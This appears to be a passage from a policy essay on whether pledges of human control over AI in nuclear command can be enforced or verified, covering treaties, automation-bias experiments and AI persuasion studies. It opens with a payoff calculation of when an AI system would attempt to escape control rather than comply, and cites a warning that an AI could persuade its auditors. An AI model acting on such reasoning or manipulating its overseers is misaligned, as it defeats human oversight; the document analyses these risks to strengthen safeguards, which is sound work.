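Even if the data centres had no generators, people could lose this leverage by disconnecting them too often. Frequent disconnection, like too many required approvals, can make compliance unattractive to the AI system. If complying were worth only 40 to the system, it would do better to make the attempt, which was worth 45.

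## Whether the reservations can be enforced

The payoff inequality assumes that a reservation is still in place when it is needed. But a president can go back on a statement, an army can ignore a contract, and an engineer can bypass a circuit breaker. The table shows who could break or undo each kind of reservation, who would notice, and what would follow.

| Instrument | Who could break or undo it | Who would notice | What would follow |
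|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement (Lima, 2024) | Either government | Perhaps only spies or defectors | Criticism, and an excuse for the other side to do the same |
| UN resolution (80/23) | Any state | Perhaps only spies or defectors | Criticism at the UN |
| Statute (section 1638) | The Pentagon by ignoring it, Congress by repealing it | Congressional staff, auditors, whistleblowers | Hearings or budget cuts, but no set penalty |
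| Military directive (3000.09) | A commander by disobeying it, the Pentagon by rewriting it | Officials who review weapons | Discipline for the commander, nothing for the Pentagon |
| Contract (Anthropic, OpenAI) | The customer | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses the model | A lawsuit or the loss of the service |
| Physical lock (missile codes, hand-operated breakers) | Anyone with the codes or access to the equipment | Usually staff on site | The action fails until someone gets past the lock |

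Only the physical lock works when nobody is watching. A missile crew without the unlocking codes can't launch. But a lock mainly restrains people other than its owner, so the United States could rewire its own missiles, and China would probably never find out.

A statute can be nearly as strong against a government's own officials. Congress can forbid spending on something, as Senator Markey's bill on autonomous nuclear launch would have done, and officials who spend the money anyway can face prosecution. In Section 1638, Congress only declared a policy and did not use this power.

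Most of these instruments restrain subordinates better than they restrain the people who wrote them. That is still useful because an overeager commander or contractor could do a lot of harm. Only the joint statement and the resolution address rival governments, and they are also the easiest for a government to break unnoticed.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

A satellite can photograph a missile silo under construction. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces until February 2026, allowed each side to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

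Inspectors can sometimes settle a question with a physical measurement. An earlier treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could therefore identify a missile without opening it or trusting Soviet officers.

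AI has no equivalent of the neutron count used in nuclear arms inspections. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that satellites can't see AI development, because it happens indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. He also doubts that inspections would help much, because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

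Reading the code would also reveal secrets. Suppose Chinese inspectors could study the American program that decides whether a group of radar tracks is an attack. They would learn which tracks the program ignores, and China could then design missiles that produce those tracks. No government would accept that risk to prove it was keeping a promise.

Even full access might not let inspectors confirm that a reservation is being honored. An AI model consists largely of numbers that people can't read as rules, and Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for interpreting those numbers do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors could take a *hash* of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it on the next visit. A matching hash would show that the file was the same without revealing its contents, but it would not show that the computer uses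 that file in a crisis, or that there isn't a second computer in the next room.

The pledges also concern what people do. An inspector might find an officer at every desk the rules require and still not know whether the officers ever question what they see on their screens.

This uncertainty could make states less safe. According to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), countries without nuclear weapons argue that when states can't easily check how far others have integrated AI, it worsens the *security dilemma*, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another. A government that can't tell whether a rival has automated its warning system may assume it has, and automate its own to keep up.

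### Which proposals check a fact

No one can check for human control until it has been defined. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. If one government counts an officer watching a screen as human control and another counts only an officer who checks the sensors, both can report full compliance but mean different things.

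Shared definitions, regular reports on how each military uses AI, and meetings where officers explain their procedures would not by themselves verify anything. Fujimoto and Benz call such steps *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

The reservations can still be worth having. If American officers explained that two teams of people assess every missile warning before it reaches the president, Chinese officials would have some reason to worry less about an accidental launch. The Americans might be lying, but they would have to keep the story consistent through years of meetings, exercises and leaks.

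A country that adopts Kimball's proposals could at least check its own compliance with some of them. Engineers could test a firebreak by feeding a simulated attack into a copy of the system and seeing whether an order gets through without a person's approval. They could trace the cables and look for radio links to check whether warning computers are physically separate from launch systems. An independent auditor with a security clearance could repeat both tests. The Government Accountability Office has already done a simpler check by asking Pentagon AI projects whether they follow the department's own principles.

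Congress can check the firebreak, but a rival such as China could not repeat these tests without entering the command centres, so it would have to trust the results. Publishing the auditor's findings would help a little, especially if some were embarrassing, because a government that wanted to deceive would be unlikely to invent its own failures.

### Two promises that nobody inspected

States have made important promises without inspections before. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them for Russia in January 1992. Under these *presidential nuclear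 initiatives*, the two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or mutual inspections.

The promises worked largely because both governments wanted to do what they promised anyway. Bush spoke five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, when both sides had reason to fear that someone might steal or seize small nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. But American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises on ground-launched weapons, and without inspections nobody could settle the dispute.

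The Biological Weapons Convention was much less effective. It entered into force in 1975 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

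In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Biological Weapons Convention's remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Foreign governments learned much more in 1989, when a senior scientist from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, defected to Britain. Yeltsin admitted to the weapons programme in 1992.

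A calculation shows why the outcomes differed. Suppose a state gains 10 from a secret breach and loses 50 if others catch it. With a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the breach is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 on average, so the state cheats. Inspections that raised the chance above about 17 per cent would stop it. If the state gained nothing from a breach, it would keep its promise without any inspections.

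The promise that a leader will decide on nuclear use resembles the 1991 initiatives, because few leaders would want to give that power to a machine. A state that automated retaliation to frighten its enemies would also have to tell them, which would expose the breach. The Soviet Union, a partial exception, kept Perimeter secret, apparently because the system was partly meant to reassure its own leaders.

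The broader promises to keep people involved in informing the leader are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. A military could move faster by letting software assess warnings, and that software could look like ordinary data analysis, much as Biopreparat looked like a drug company. Competition makes this more tempting, since each side may fear that the other has already taken people out of the process.

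The 1991 promises were also easier to believe than the AI pledges because Bush and Gorbachev had to move weapons out of depots and off ships, and other governments could see some of this. A government that promises to keep a human in the loop may not have to change anything.

### What people do with a machine's advice

A state can do exactly what it promised and still let the human decision become a formality. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer.

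People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance was 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

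This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem, because switching is often the right thing to do. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, respondents also switched slightly more often for a human than for AI, so they were not simply deferring to machines.

A follow-up paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured mistakes directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

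These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training made the difference, because West Point selects its students and the two groups took the test three years apart. Once the researchers controlled for group, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Both groups rejected correct recommendations in about 45 per cent of trials, so the cadets were no better at using good advice. Some people who rejected it may have been confident in their own answer rather than suspicious of the machine.

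Ben Green of the University of Michigan is more pessimistic. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws, that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as courts and welfare. Their provisions range from the EU's restriction on decisions "based solely on automated processing" to Washington State's requirement of "meaningful human review" for some uses of facial recognition. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

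Green's second criticism is that the policies let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require the agency, before using the algorithm, to show that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval.

His evidence comes from civilian agencies, and the West Point results suggest that some groups do better than others. But his remedy would suit the military too, with a security-cleared committee replacing the public where secrecy requires it. Under Directive 3000.09, officials already check that operators can understand a weapon's controls, and they could also ask how often those operators catch the weapon's mistakes.

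### AI systems that persuade the person deciding

The aircraft experiments used one-line recommendations, but an AI system can also argue for what it recommends. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

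AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and it still won by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the AI had to keep its replies to about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending them. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words nearly instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their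 partner was making things up.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections but less so about approvals, because an officer needs to stay persuaded only long enough to approve a strike.

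Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with goals of its own could use persuasion on the people who audit it. They did not test this. Their participants were paid volunteers discussing politics, and a trained operator with a checklist might be harder to persuade. Still, the results suggest an easy precaution, which is to limit how much an AI system can write to the person who must approve its actions. A short message may, however, leave out something important.

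### What keeps the decision real

The evidence supports four conditions for a real decision, though not equally well.

People seem to need time to review a decision, but it helps only if they use it to check something. The captain of the *Vincennes* had almost four minutes and still shot down an airliner. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with a more obscured view of the aircraft, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, but 20 seconds would be too short for any real check.

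Giving the human decision-maker independent information is the safeguard with the strongest support. The officers who caught the false nuclear alarm of 1979 did so by calling the radar and satellite sites. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet had no working signal to show that their computer was wrong. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had only the conversation to judge by, and they could not tell true claims from false ones. Independent information has to come from a source that the AI system does not write, summarise or select.

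People who got every practice round right in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. But practice with a machine that is always right may do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

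Supervisors could plant errors to keep operators alert and to measure how many they catch. Suppose an operator reviews 100 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong once in 10,000. The operator would meet a real mistake about once every 100 days, which is too seldom to stay alert. If supervisors added one false recommendation a day and cancelled it before anyone acted on it, they would know after 100 days whether the operator had caught 95 of them or 30. Airports already test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Nuclear forces would have to use separate training computers, because a simulated attack run on a live warning computer caused the 1979 false alarm.

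The evidence on the right to refuse is mostly anecdotal. Stanislav Petrov treated an alarm as false when his orders were to pass it on, and his superiors later reprimanded him, officially for not keeping his logbook up to date. An officer who expects similar treatment has a reason to approve whatever the machine recommends. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can cause the same problem if its procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Training individual officers won't fix this, because the fault lies with the organisation.

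Planted errors would also show whether the right to refuse is real. If an officer has approved 10,000 recommendations and refused none, the system may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking. An officer who catches the planted errors is still checking. An auditor could compare catch rates across units without reading any secret code, so this is one of the few ways to measure whether a human is in the loop in practice.

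### What an unverifiable pledge can still do

Sceptics say that a promise isn't binding if nobody can check whether it is kept. Lin comes close to this view, since he considers any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable and concludes that states should not rely on such agreements to make themselves safer. But he also thinks a state can reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it, whatever its rivals do.

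Supporters reply that the pledges set norms, shape what militaries buy and open the way to talks. Most nuclear-armed states have now affirmed some version of the norm. This does not show that the norm has changed what they do, because none of them is known to have planned to give AI the launch decision.

A government's promise of human control has a more practical effect on procurement. An official writing the requirements for a new warning system can insist on a step where a person checks the data, and can cite the promise if a contractor wants to remove it. Policy can also be written into a purchase contract, as in OpenAI's, which limits the company's models wherever Pentagon policy requires human control. But the October audit of Pentagon AI projects found that this doesn't happen automatically.

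The record on talks is the weakest. Jake Sullivan hoped the Lima statement would lead to further work, but Kimball (2026) noted in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that by September the nuclear-weapon states had still not held sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice.

The pledges are therefore more useful as instructions to a government's own officials than as reassurance to its rivals. To reassure a rival, a government would have to do something visible, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991. It could give up its silo-based missiles, for example, since silos are visible by satellite. That would also give a president more time to check a warning.
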